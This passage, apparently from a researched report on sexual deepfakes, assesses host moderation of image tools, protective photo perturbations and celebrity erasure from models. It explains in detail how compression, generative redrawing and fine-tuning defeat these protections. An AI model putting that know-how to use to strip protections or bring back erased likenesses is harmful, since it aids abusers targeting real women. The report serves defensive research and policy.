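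They don't show that the other 96% were private people. As Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge, nobody knows how many of the uploaded pictures showed a real person, and some users edit pictures of women who don't exist. The sample also includes only people who chose a tool that works from one photograph, so it can't be used to estimate how many others train adapters at home.

### What a host can check

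An operator that runs a model on a server can intervene each time a user generates an image, but a hub can't once the file has been downloaded. Checks exist for each stage of a request.

A prompt filter checks the instruction before the model runs. It costs little to run and would stop a blunt request like the one the investigators used. Word lists work poorly on indirect phrasing and across the 33 languages in the logs, though a language model used as the filter should do better. The host can also check the uploaded photograph and, for instance, refuse any sexual edit if the person looks like a child.

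An output classifier checks the finished picture before the user sees it, so it doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. Few Spaces had moderation, and most of those that did used the safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion, which raises an error when it detects explicit content. But a checker that detects only nudity can't distinguish a fake of a real woman from a painting of an imaginary one, and it can allow a degrading picture in which the victim is clothed.

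Face matching tries to separate the fake of a real person from other sexual material. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, propose comparing the face in the uploaded photograph with the face in the result and flagging the image if the person is the same and the content is sexual. With *f* for the face-recognition model, *x*<sub>in</sub> for the upload, *x*<sub>out</sub> for the result and *p* for the output of a sexual-content classifier, the rule amounts to

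$$\cos\big(f(x_{\text{in}}),\, f(x_{\text{out}})\big) \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad p(x_{\text{out}}) \ge \kappa$$

Free software already exists for both halves. The operator must choose the thresholds *τ* and *κ*, and Bouchaud and Faddoul concede that the choice of *τ* is arbitrary. Setting *τ* too high lets through fakes that the victim's friends would recognise, while setting it too low flags pictures of someone else. They report no error rates. Their rule also needs an uploaded face to compare, so it would miss a celebrity whom the user only named. They suggest adding celebrity recognition for that case.

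The rule also can't distinguish a real person from an invented character, or a victim from a performer editing her own portrait. A host that doesn't want to investigate consent could refuse sexual edits of any uploaded picture of a person. That would block some legitimate work, but for a free public demo with anonymous users, the loss seems small compared with the harm it would prevent.

Safeguards on hosted models depend on the company maintaining them. xAI added restrictions to Grok in January 2026. According to Euronews (2026), AI Forensics then analysed 2,000 user conversations from 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority still depicted nudity or sexual activity. Yet Grok refused when Euronews asked it for a sexual image the next day. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works, so outside testers have to try many requests.

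### Hugging Face's reply

Stan writes that the AI industry treats Hugging Face as "neutral plumbing", a place to store and share models. That description fits a downloadable file better than a Space, because when a Space runs on Hugging Face's servers, the company supplies the computing power that makes the picture. Its content policy already forbids sexual content made without consent.

The letter released by the Joint Economic Committee cites a WIRED report for Hugging Face's position. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and was working on it, but maintained that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

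Each Hugging Face Space runs code that its owner wrote, so Hugging Face can't add the same filter to every Space without knowing where each program receives a prompt or returns an image. Requiring owners to add a filter would be easier, but someone would have to check that they did.

Bouchaud and Faddoul propose testing each Space in advance instead of checking individual requests. They note that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a common framework for building demos. Gradio gives nearly every application a standard interface that other software can call, so Hugging Face could send each of these Spaces a test picture and see whether it returns a sexual image with the same face. By August 2026 the investigators had built a system that did this and had found several Spaces that could digitally undress any person in a picture.

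This makes it much less important whether Hugging Face can filter every request. If the company can find the Spaces that undress people, it can suspend them or demand that their owners install a filter. The system would have to repeat its tests, since an owner can change a Space after it passes. About a sixth of the trending Spaces don't use Gradio, and the technical note omits how many Spaces the system tested and how many capable ones it missed. Even so, an outside non-profit had a working version within days or weeks of publishing its report, and Hugging Face has far better access because it operates the servers.

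Hassan raised the same points in her letter. She asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how Hugging Face detected prompts that broke its rules, and whether it had ever attempted to filter prompts or scan outputs and, if so, which technical limits had prevented it. She also asked about the timeline for closing the "gap", how a victim can report a tool, and how responsibility is divided between Hugging Face, the owner of a Space, the model's developer and any outside service. The division of responsibility matters because each party can currently say that another is responsible. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a reply.

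Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Childhood, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content. An EU ban on nudification systems was then due to take effect on 2 December.

### Fakes made at home

None of these checks affects a model that someone runs on their own computer. Stable Diffusion, SDXL, Flux, Wan and Hunyuan (another open-weight video model) account for about 64% of the 4chan fakes that the researchers could assign to a model. Some of those fakes will have come from hosted services that run open-weight models, so the share made on people's own computers was probably lower, but the data don't allow an estimate.

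Some people don't have the hardware to work at home. *From Celebrities to Anyone* gives the memory requirement as 8 gigabytes for an image model such as SDXL and 24 gigabytes for the version of the video model Wan it describes. Many users' graphics cards don't have 24 gigabytes, so better moderation of hosted tools might prevent more videos than still images.

A person without the hardware can still ask someone who has it. On the 4chan board, 22.6% of requests had a matching fake in the same thread. In the 2025 study of 4chan's recurring thread, a few per cent of requests received a direct answer. The newer figure is much higher partly because it counts any fake with the same face, even if its maker was responding to somebody else, though it could also miss answers in which the face was unclear. Some of the board's most active makers also advertise paid commissions on private channels, and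 17 of the 61 named accounts gave other users practical advice on making fakes themselves.

Removing a Space doesn't remove the model behind it, either. If the weights are public, a visitor with the right hardware can download them and make the same edits at home.

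## Can people protect their photographs from being used for training?

People can add a faint change to a photograph that, at least in laboratory tests, makes a model trained on it work poorly. But the protection often fails if someone compresses or cleans the picture, or trains a newer model than the protection was designed for. It also does nothing for photographs already online.

These changes are called protective perturbations. They are one of the few controls that could affect someone who fine-tunes a model entirely at home, and they don't depend on the model's developer, as safeguards built into a model's weights do.

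### How a faint change can disrupt training

The idea comes from adversarial examples, which researchers first studied in image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture with changes too slight for people to notice that still make the software give a wrong answer. For an image generator, the defender looks for the change that most increases the model's error when it tries to remove noise from the photograph:

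$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad |\delta_j| \le \eta \ \text{ for every } j$$

Here *x* is the photograph, *δ* the perturbation, *θ* the model's weights and *L* the denoising error that training normally reduces. The limit *η* is the most that each colour value *j* can change. If colour values run from 0 to 255 and *η* is 5, a value of 120 can become anything from 115 to 125.

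A program finds *δ* by calculating, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. It shifts each value slightly in the direction that increases the error, brings any that have passed the limit back within it, and repeats.

### Anti-DreamBooth

This calculation assumes that the weights stay fixed, but someone who trains a model on the photographs changes the weights. *Anti-DreamBooth* therefore treats the problem as one optimisation inside another:

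$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \eta} L(\theta^{*},\, x_i) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{DB}}(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i)$$

The person has *n* photographs, where *x_i* is one of the originals and *δ_i* is its perturbation. In the right-hand part, the trainer has only the protected photographs and adjusts the weights *θ* to minimise DreamBooth's training loss, *L*<sub>DB</sub>, which produces the trained model, *θ\**. In the left-hand part, the defender chooses each perturbation, within the limit *η*, to make that model as bad as possible at reconstructing the original photograph.

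Solving this exactly is impractical because each small change to a perturbation would require training another model. Anti-DreamBooth briefly trains a stand-in model, adjusts the perturbations to raise the model's error on the protected photographs, trains the model on the altered photographs, and repeats. The defender is trying to increase roughly the same loss that the trainer is trying to reduce.

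In 2023 this method worked well on the models then available. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and photographs of 50 people, the share of generated images with no detectable face rose from 7% to 63%, and the average identity score of the remaining images fell from 0.63 to 0.33. The effect was weaker on another set of 50 people, where 31% of images had no detectable face and the rest had an average score of 0.50. The method also lowered the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and for LoRA training, where the score fell from 0.52 to 0.23.

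Forty people also judged sets of six generated images. On average, they thought 3.7 images per set showed the right person when the training photographs were unprotected, compared with 1.16 when they were protected. The protection prevented most of the recognisable likenesses, but a user could still generate more images and keep the recognisable ones.

A higher limit gives better protection but makes the perturbation easier to see. Tripling Anti-DreamBooth's usual limit cut the identity score to 0.15 but left the photographs much more distorted, which few people would accept in their personal pictures.

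### From minutes to a fraction of a second

Anti-DreamBooth is also slow, because it runs a new optimisation for each set of photographs. Guo, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting your portraits*, replaced this with Real-time Identity Defender (RID), a network that produces a perturbation in a single pass. They trained it once, on 70,000 face photographs, with an objective that is roughly

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\theta,\, x+g_\phi(x))\big]$$

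where *g_φ* is the network and *φ* stands for its weights. The search is now for one set of weights that works on average across many faces, and the image model's own weights *θ* stay fixed. The network's last layer keeps its output within the limit. Because this objective alone left faint grid patterns, Guo and colleagues also trained the network to imitate Anti-DreamBooth's perturbations on a tenth of the photographs.

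RID took 0.12 seconds per photograph on a data-centre processor and 1.1 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor, while Guo and colleagues measured more than 500 seconds for the older methods. Protecting 200 photographs would take under four minutes on the desktop processor, compared with about 28 hours for a method that needs 500 seconds per photograph.

In tests on 15 people, the smallest perturbation lowered the identity score from 0.59 to about 0.4, and larger ones lowered it to around 0.3. Random noise of similar strength had little lasting effect on training, so the protection comes from the pattern of the perturbation.

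RID performed less well in a later test. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, trained LoRAs of 20 people on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that RID lowered the identity score only from 0.454 to 0.380. They were promoting a rival method, so the result warrants some caution, but they used the version of RID its makers released.

### Why raising the error isn't enough

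Park and colleagues' protective diffusion model (PDM) is probably the strongest method so far against training on the older Stable Diffusion models. It generates each perturbation over 50 steps, much as an image model generates a picture, and takes about one second on a current gaming graphics card. Park and colleagues measure protection by multiplying the identity score by the share of images with a detectable face. PDM cut the combined score from 0.443 to 0.061, while PhotoGuard, the best of nine older methods, cut it to 0.151.

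Much of the improvement comes from a new objective. Let *r* be the model's error on a noisy photograph, meaning its guess at the noise minus the actual noise. Anti-DreamBooth and similar methods make *r* larger in whatever direction is easiest, which may differ from one photograph to the next. PDM pushes the error in the same direction for every photograph, by maximising

$$\frac{\langle r_p,\, r_t\rangle}{\lVert r_t\rVert}$$

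Here *r_p* is the error on the protected photograph and *r_t* is the average error on one fixed target image. The fraction measures how far *r_p* extends in the direction of *r_t*. The reasoning is that a model trained on many photographs with the same error learns a consistent bias and repeats it in the pictures it generates. Errors that vary between photographs don't add up this way.

The tests support this explanation. Maximizing the error without restricting its direction increased its size from 40.5 to 57.4 but lowered the combined score only from 0.406 to 0.346. Pushing the error in the shared direction increased its size less, to 52.1, but lowered the score to 0.069. A high training loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the face is protected.

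### Flux, video and editing

The best result for Flux comes from *No Way To Steal My Face*. Its method, IDGuardian, alters a photograph so that face-recognition and image-recognition software extract the wrong features, and also steers the generation process away from the real face. On FLUX.1-dev, IDGuardian reduced the identity score from 0.673 to 0.301, while Anti-DreamBooth reduced it only to 0.594.

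However, that test used InfiniteYou, a general tool that inserts a face from a reference photograph, so it is weak evidence about protection against a LoRA trained on Flux. The test closest to adapter training used DreamBooth. There, IDGuardian cut the score from 0.525 to 0.336, almost the same as the 0.337 reached by AdvDM, a method from 2023. IDGuardian's advantage is thus mainly against tools that need no training. It also takes 47 seconds per photograph, far longer than RID or PDM.

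Video seems harder to protect. *KVeil* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a 2026 competition to protect videos of faces. One phase included LoRA training on a version of Wan, the model family behind most of the 4chan videos, and tested whether the protection carried over to other video models. The winner scored 38.88 out of 100 in that phase and 77.72 in an easier phase without training. The score combines several measures, including how visible the perturbation is, so it isn't the percentage of faces protected. Li and colleagues argue that older protections do badly on current video models because the models filter out the perturbation as noise.

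Photographs also need protection against editing models. *VETO* (2026) presents a perturbation that resisted nine harmful edits by FLUX.2. But *Copying As Defense* (2026) points out that protection against one kind of manipulation may do little against another. People who protect their photographs from LoRA training can't assume that the photographs are also protected from editing.

### Compression and cleaning

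Websites routinely compress and resize pictures, and people share screenshots of them. This discards fine detail that viewers hardly notice, and a barely visible perturbation has to be in that same detail.

*Anti-DreamBooth* says compression and blurring slightly weaken its defence, but the loss appears larger in its own results. After the mildest compression it tested, the identity score rose from 0.33 to 0.49, more than halfway back to the unprotected score of 0.63. Stronger compression raised it to between 0.56 and 0.59.

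Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, tested eight methods of protecting photographs from editing and talking-face software, after compressing and then shrinking the protected photographs. In every case, this processing made the software's output more like its output from unprotected photographs. For one method, which had been designed to survive compression by social networks, the structural similarity between edits of the protected photographs and edits of the originals rose from 0.51 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. Uploading a photograph to a website or taking a screenshot of it could therefore accidentally remove much of the protection.

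Someone can also clean a photograph deliberately, most effectively with a generative model that redraws it. The table gives Park and colleagues' combined scores for ten people, with lower scores meaning better protection. The last column is for training SDXL on photographs that had not been compressed or cleaned.

| Protection | Unprocessed, SD 1.5 | Compressed, SD 1.5 | Resized, SD 1.5 | Redrawn, SD 1.5 | Unprocessed, SDXL |
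|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.420 | 0.415 | 0.408 | 0.662 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.408 | 0.404 | 0.413 | 0.687 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.399 | 0.366 | 0.409 | 0.693 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.123 | 0.176 | 0.411 | 0.461 |

PhotoGuard offered almost no protection after ordinary compression. PDM kept most of its effect because its training included randomly compressed and resized pictures. However, redrawing the photograph removed PDM's protection completely. Park and colleagues leave open whether including redrawn pictures in the training would help.

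Other researchers report similar failures. In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four protections with DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Anti-DreamBooth lowered the identity score from 0.69 to 0.40, but three kinds of cleaning raised it to between 0.55 and 0.66. Their main figures are for one person, although they found the same pattern with others. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) proposes a method designed to survive cleaning, but that method still left an identity score of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for PhotoGuard.

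Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, tested six protections on general subjects, not faces, and measured how closely generated images resembled the training pictures. With textual inversion, the average similarity was 0.46 for unprotected pictures and 0.21 for protected ones. Compressing the protected pictures was enough to raise it to 0.37, and a fuller countermeasure raised it to 0.46, the same as for unprotected pictures.

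Some evidence suggests that protection can survive attempts to remove it. IDGuardian's score on Flux rose only from 0.301 to 0.322 after compression, and Guo and colleagues report that a version of RID trained against several image models kept most of its effect after compression and cleaning. But the developers ran these tests themselves, and outside tests have usually been harsher.

Protection that an expert can remove could still stop someone making an adapter on a whim, who may not know that the photographs are protected and may give up when the results look bad. But removal may not require skill, because adapter-training software could remove the protection from every photograph automatically, even if its users didn't know it was there.

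### Newer models and other training methods

When *Anti-DreamBooth* came out, Stable Diffusion was the only large family of open text-to-image models, so a defender could reasonably guess which model an abuser would use. Abusers can now choose from many more model families.

On SDXL, every older method that Park and colleagues tested did no better than leaving the photographs alone. PDM reduced the score from 0.662 to 0.461, but that is still higher than the score for unprotected photographs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A better image model can therefore more than make up for the damage done by the protection. This is a serious gap because SDXL was so common among the celebrity fakes on 4chan.

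Styborski and colleagues likewise found that perturbations made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 barely affected SDXL, where the average similarity was 0.35 for clean pictures and 0.33 for protected ones. *Location Matters* (2026) reports better results for its own method, with examples where a perturbation made for Stable Diffusion 2.1 also disrupted training on SDXL. Park and colleagues didn't test that method, so their results don't contradict it.

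Protection also depends on the training method. On ten objects, Styborski and colleagues found that protection cut the similarity from 0.44 to 0.18 for textual inversion, but only from 0.35 to 0.27 for LoRA. Most shared likeness adapters are LoRAs, so people may get less protection than good results against textual inversion suggest.

Even with better algorithms, defenders would also still have to choose a perturbation before they publish a photograph, and they couldn't update the copies other people save. An abuser can wait for a newer model or a better tool for removing the perturbation.

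### The photographs already online

Suppose a woman has 200 unprotected photographs online and from today protects every new one perfectly. If 20 are enough to train a likeness adapter, an abuser can sort her pictures by date and use only the old ones.

Even an abuser who pays no attention to dates would collect plenty of unprotected pictures. If she adds 50 protected photographs a year, she will have 200 of each kind after four years, and a random selection of 20 would include about ten unprotected ones. *Anti-DreamBooth* tested mixtures of this sort with four training photographs:

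| Unprotected photographs out of four | Identity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.63 |

The protection lost two-thirds of its effect when half the photographs were unprotected, and almost all of it when three-quarters were.

More generally, if a person has *n* photographs online and an abuser needs *k*, she leaves him too few only if the share she protects is greater than

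$$1-\frac{k}{n}$$

If there are 400 photographs of a person and fine-tuning needs at least 20, she would have to protect 95% of them. Some methods need even fewer. *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026) gives a figure of three to five for DreamBooth, and with a minimum of four she would have to protect more than 99%. The total also includes pictures posted by friends, schools and employers, and she may not control any of those.

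Protection makes the most sense for people with few photographs online, such as a child whose parents have not yet posted any. Old pictures also become less useful for training as a person's appearance changes, though school pictures may be enough for someone who wants to humiliate a former classmate.

### Who would apply the protection?

A person can run a program on her photographs before posting them, but she would have to do this every time and persuade her friends to do the same. A phone could do it automatically for every picture its owner shares. Guo and colleagues suggest that RID is fast enough for this, but they timed it on a desktop processor and describe phones as a future use.

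Social networks are better placed than individuals to protect photographs, because they handle pictures of a person no matter who uploads them. They could add the perturbation after their own compression and resizing, which would avoid one cause of failure. They could also replace the old pictures on their servers with protected versions, but copies that people had already saved would stay unprotected.

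A large company could probably afford the computing. At PDM's speed of 1.04 seconds per photograph, one graphics card could process about 83,000 photographs a day, so a site that received 100 million a day would need around 1,200 cards. That timing is for pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, and full-sized photographs would take longer. The company might worry more about making all its users' photographs look slightly worse for a benefit that may disappear with the next image model.

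*Anti-DreamBooth* raises the possibility of its system being "used by all social media with lawmakers' support", but doesn't report any adoption. The evidence for RID, IDGuardian and PDM also comes from laboratory tests, in which researchers protected pictures from public collections and trained the models themselves. Such tests can't show how many abusers would clean the photographs, find older ones or give up.

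A social network could test whether protection reduces fakes by protecting the photographs of a random half of its new users and comparing how often each half later reported fakes of themselves. New users would be the best group to study because many would have few old photographs online. The comparison should include fakes made with editing models, since an abuser whose adapter fails may switch to one. Chen and colleagues warn that current defences offer "a false sense of security", so the network should also check whether people who know about the protection start posting more pictures of themselves.

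## Can a person be removed from a model before its release?

A developer can edit a model so that it no longer produces a celebrity's likeness when prompted with her name, and current methods do this well. But the edit does little to stop someone from training an adapter to reproduce her likeness, because the adapter learns it from her photographs. The edit also doesn't help most private people, because the model never learned their faces.

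Researchers call this kind of edit concept erasure, or identity unlearning when the concept is a person. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) recommend it in *MACE* for the many pictures already online, which protective perturbations can't cover.

### Whose face a base model has learned

A base model learns from pictures with captions. If a film star's name often appears in captions beside her face, training can reduce the model's error by linking the two, so a prompt with her name later produces her face. A woman who isn't famous may appear in a few of the pictures, but the captions probably don't name her, and if they do, she may share the name with many other people. Linking her name to her face would then barely reduce the model's error, so a prompt with her name produces an invented woman.

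Even among celebrities, base models reproduce some faces more consistently than others. In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) generated celebrities with Stable Diffusion 1.4 using three differently worded prompts and compared the faces. The similarity between faces of the same celebrity ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66. At 0.15, the faces hardly look like the same person, so there is little likeness to erase.

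### Erased Stable Diffusion: steering away from a name

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced, needs only the person's name. It keeps one frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy towards this target:

$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

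Here *x_t* is a partly generated picture, *t* indicates how much noise is left in it, and *c* is the name. The frozen copy has weights *θ\** and the edited copy has weights *θ*. Each *ε* is a copy's estimate of the noise, and if *c* is missing, the estimate is made without a prompt. The constant *γ*, usually 1, sets the strength of the erasure.

The expression in square brackets is the difference the name makes to the guess. Image generators normally exaggerate this difference to make a picture match its prompt, but ESD subtracts it from the guess made without the name. For example, if the frozen copy's guess for one value in the picture is 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it, the name adds 0.3, so the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

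To erase Angela Merkel, for example, a program uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that it edits. The edited copy partly generates a picture from her name, and the frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with her name and once without. The program combines the two predictions into a target and adjusts the edited copy so that its own prediction comes closer to that target. After 1,000 adjustments, a prompt with her name should steer the edited copy away from her face. The developer doesn't need any photographs of her, because the frozen copy supplies what the model has learned about her.

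The developer also has to choose which weights to adjust. Changing only the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt to the picture, mostly affects prompts that contain the person's name. Changing the other layers affects pictures more generally. Gandikota and colleagues prefer this second approach for removing nudity, because nudity can appear when nobody has asked for it.

### Unified Concept Editing: redirecting a name

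Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates the new weights directly, without any training. In a cross-attention layer, one matrix turns each word's embedding into a "key", which helps decide which parts of the picture respond to the word. Another turns it into a "value", which determines what the word contributes there. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace each of these matrices with the one that minimises

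$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^{*} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert_2^2$$

*W*<sup>old</sup> is the original matrix and *W* is its replacement. *E* is the set of embeddings to erase, and *P* is the set to preserve. For each erased embedding *c_i*, the developer chooses a substitute, and *v_i\** is the original matrix's output for that substitute. The double bars denote the length of a vector, so each term is a squared error.

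For Merkel, the substitute might be "a person". The first sum is small if her name now gives the output that "a person" used to give. The second is small if the names in *P*, such as Barack Obama, still give their old outputs. The matrix that minimises the total is

$$W = \Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} v_i^{*} c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

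where ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row.

A toy case with two-dimensional embeddings shows why this works. If *m* for Merkel and *o* for Obama have length 1 and are at right angles, the second bracket is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the formula reduces to *W = v\*m*<sup>⊤</sup> + *W*<sup>old</sup>*oo*<sup>⊤</sup>. Multiplying *W* by *m* gives *v\**, so Merkel's name now works like "a person". Multiplying it by *o* still gives *W*<sup>old</sup>*o*, so Obama's name works as before.

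The embeddings of real people's names aren't at right angles to each other. Shivam and colleagues measured similarities inside Stable Diffusion's text encoder of 0.39 between Obama and Joe Biden and 0.46 between the footballers Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi. Multiplying similar embeddings by the same matrix gives similar outputs, so redirecting one name tends to redirect similar names too, unless the developer includes them in *P*.

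The calculation takes less than a minute, but too many of these edits degrade the model's images. Gandikota and colleagues erased growing numbers of artists and measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated pictures are more like real ones. FID was 14.5 for the original model and 15.1 after 100 erasures, but 72.4 after 500.

### Erasing 100 celebrities at once

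*MACE* is the best-known attempt to erase many people from a model. It first adjusts cross-attention so that the other words in a prompt no longer carry traces of a person's name. It then trains a LoRA for each person, the same kind of file people use to add a likeness, to weaken the name's influence on the picture. Finally, it merges all the LoRAs into the model.

Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whose pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were easy to recognise. They erased 100 from the model and kept the other 100 to check for side effects. They measured recognition by counting how often the first answer from the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, software that names the celebrity in a picture, was correct.

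*MACE* cut recognition of the erased celebrities from 96.5% to 4.3%. Recognition of the others also fell, from 93.9% to 84.6%, so about one in ten of the likenesses it was supposed to preserve became unrecognizable. Shared names are one cause of such damage. For example, Bill Clinton was to be erased and the actor Bill Murray was to be kept. *MACE* limits the damage by concentrating its training on the later stages of generation, when a vague face becomes a particular person's. Without this focus, recognition of the retained celebrities fell to 61.8%.

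Lu and colleagues considered the quality of ordinary pictures acceptable after 100 erasures. In their tests, UCE's picture quality fell once it erased more than ten celebrities, although they gave it only 100 people to preserve, far fewer than in UCE's own tests. ESD removed the celebrities but often produced pictures without a face. MACE also did worse with 100 names than with ten, and Lu and colleagues warn that this decline could be a problem for anyone who wants to erase thousands.

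The 4.3% rate is low but doesn't rule out abuse. If it applied equally to everyone erased, someone who generated 50 pictures of one celebrity would get about two that the detector recognised. The test also counts a person as recognised only if the detector's first answer is correct, so a picture attributed to a different actress counts as a successful erasure, even if the erased actress's fans would know her at once.

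### Newer models and newer tests

Most early removal methods edit the separate cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion. Flux doesn't have these because it processes the words and the picture together. *EraseAnything++* (2026) argues that older methods therefore only partly remove concepts from Flux.

For very famous people, though, adapted versions of the older methods seem to work. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) erased Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel from FLUX.1 [dev] in separate tests, then used Google's Gemini model to check 100 pictures of the erased person and pictures of Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama.

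| Method | Einstein still recognised | Other three still recognised | Merkel still recognised | Other three still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 1% | 55% | 0% | 68% |
| UCE | 0% | 77% | 0% | 73% |
| EraseFlow | 2% | 58% | 0% | 17% |
| GEM | 1% | 83% | 0% | 75% |

GEM, the new method, trains the edited model to move towards what the original would do with a harmless prompt and away from what it would do with the name:

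$$L = \max\big(0,\; d_{\text{pos}} - \eta\, d_{\text{neg}}\big)$$

Here *d*<sub>pos</sub> is the distance from the harmless prediction, *d*<sub>neg</sub> is the distance from the prediction for the name, and *η* sets the weight of *d*<sub>neg</sub>.

All four methods removed the target almost completely, so they differ mainly in how much they damage the model's pictures of other people. When EraseFlow, an earlier method for Flux, erased Merkel, it made the other three people unrecognisable in five out of six pictures. GEM's lead over UCE in that test was about five pictures in 300, which is too small to mean much.

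Shivam and colleagues concentrate on this damage to similar people. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and changes the prompt's representation each time someone generates a picture. For each word, a second network produces a list of features, *z*. The method finds the direction *d* that separates prompts naming the person from other prompts, then makes the correction

$$z' = z - \alpha d, \qquad \alpha = \max\big((z-\mu)\cdot d,\; 0\big)$$

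where *μ* is the average for prompts that don't name the person and *d* has length 1. The quantity *α* measures how strongly the word points to that person. If *α* is zero, the word stays as it was.

In a test of the method on eight celebrities with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the resulting faces had an average similarity of 0.16 to the unedited model's pictures of the same celebrity. The average was 0.76 for related people, who were supposed to stay the same. These averages come from only 38 and 56 pictures, respectively, and the software found no face in a fifth of the target pictures. The method can also respond to descriptions. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that Elon Musk's name did, so the method may catch some prompts that a list of banned names would miss.

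Shivam and colleagues say that no standard benchmark exists for removing one person while preserving similar ones, so they made their own from prompts about 100 celebrities. Other recent papers also run their tests on famous people. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt, and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) erases ten film and fashion celebrities. They use celebrities because a test that starts from a name needs a person whom the model can draw from that name.

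Some tools take a face as input, and these can be changed to stop reproducing a particular private person. *PIU* (2026) works on Arc2Face, a model that generates faces from the numerical output of face-recognition software. It retrains the model to produce a similar but different face when given the numbers for the person who wants to be removed. *IREU* (2026) does something comparable for portrait generators that take a photograph, by changing the part that processes the photograph. Both methods protect people only where users can't replace the edited model with another.

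### Do erased people come back?

ESD's makers wrote in 2023 that their erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights." Later studies contradict this.

People erased from a model can reappear in its output even when nobody is trying to bring them back. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to erase celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each resulting model on pictures of other, randomly chosen celebrities. The table gives the share of generated pictures in which the GIPHY detector recognised the erased person.

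| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Suriyakumar and colleagues call this concept resurgence. They explain it with a simplified, linear model in which erasure removes the weights' response in certain directions. If training on new pictures pushes the weights even partly along those directions, some of the erased concept returns. Faces share many features, so training on one celebrity can easily restore part of another's likeness. The results are consistent with the proof, although it doesn't cover a full image model.

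UCE was an exception, as its erasures survived ordinary LoRA training completely and full fine-tuning almost completely. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that they last because UCE redirects the name itself within a small set of weights, which later training may hardly disturb. A badly damaged model would also score low before and after this training, but that explanation seems less likely here because they chose settings in which the models could still draw other things well.

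The result changes when the new training pictures show the erased concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports erasing Van Gogh's style with six methods and then training a LoRA on Van Gogh-style pictures. With five methods, including UCE, more than 80% of the generated pictures had the style again. The sixth, AdvUnlearn, kept the style out of 72.5% of pictures, down from 92% before the training. UCE can thus withstand training on other celebrities but not on the concept it erased, which is much closer to what someone making a likeness adapter does.

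Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, likewise found that erased concepts often returned after light fine-tuning.

### Why an adapter doesn't need what was erased

These experiments concern models regaining content that was removed from them. An adapter can reproduce a person's likeness even if the model regains nothing, because the adapter learns the likeness from training photographs of that person.

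Erasing a film star from a model, even perfectly, wouldn't stop an adapter from reproducing the star's likeness, because adapters already work for people the model never learned, such as somebody's neighbour. They rely on the model's general knowledge of faces and bodies, which a developer can't erase without ruining the model for ordinary portraits.

If the erasure shifts generated images away from the person's face, the adapter can learn to reverse that shift. The erasure may not even affect the adapter, since adapter makers often tie the likeness to a new trigger word instead of the person's name.

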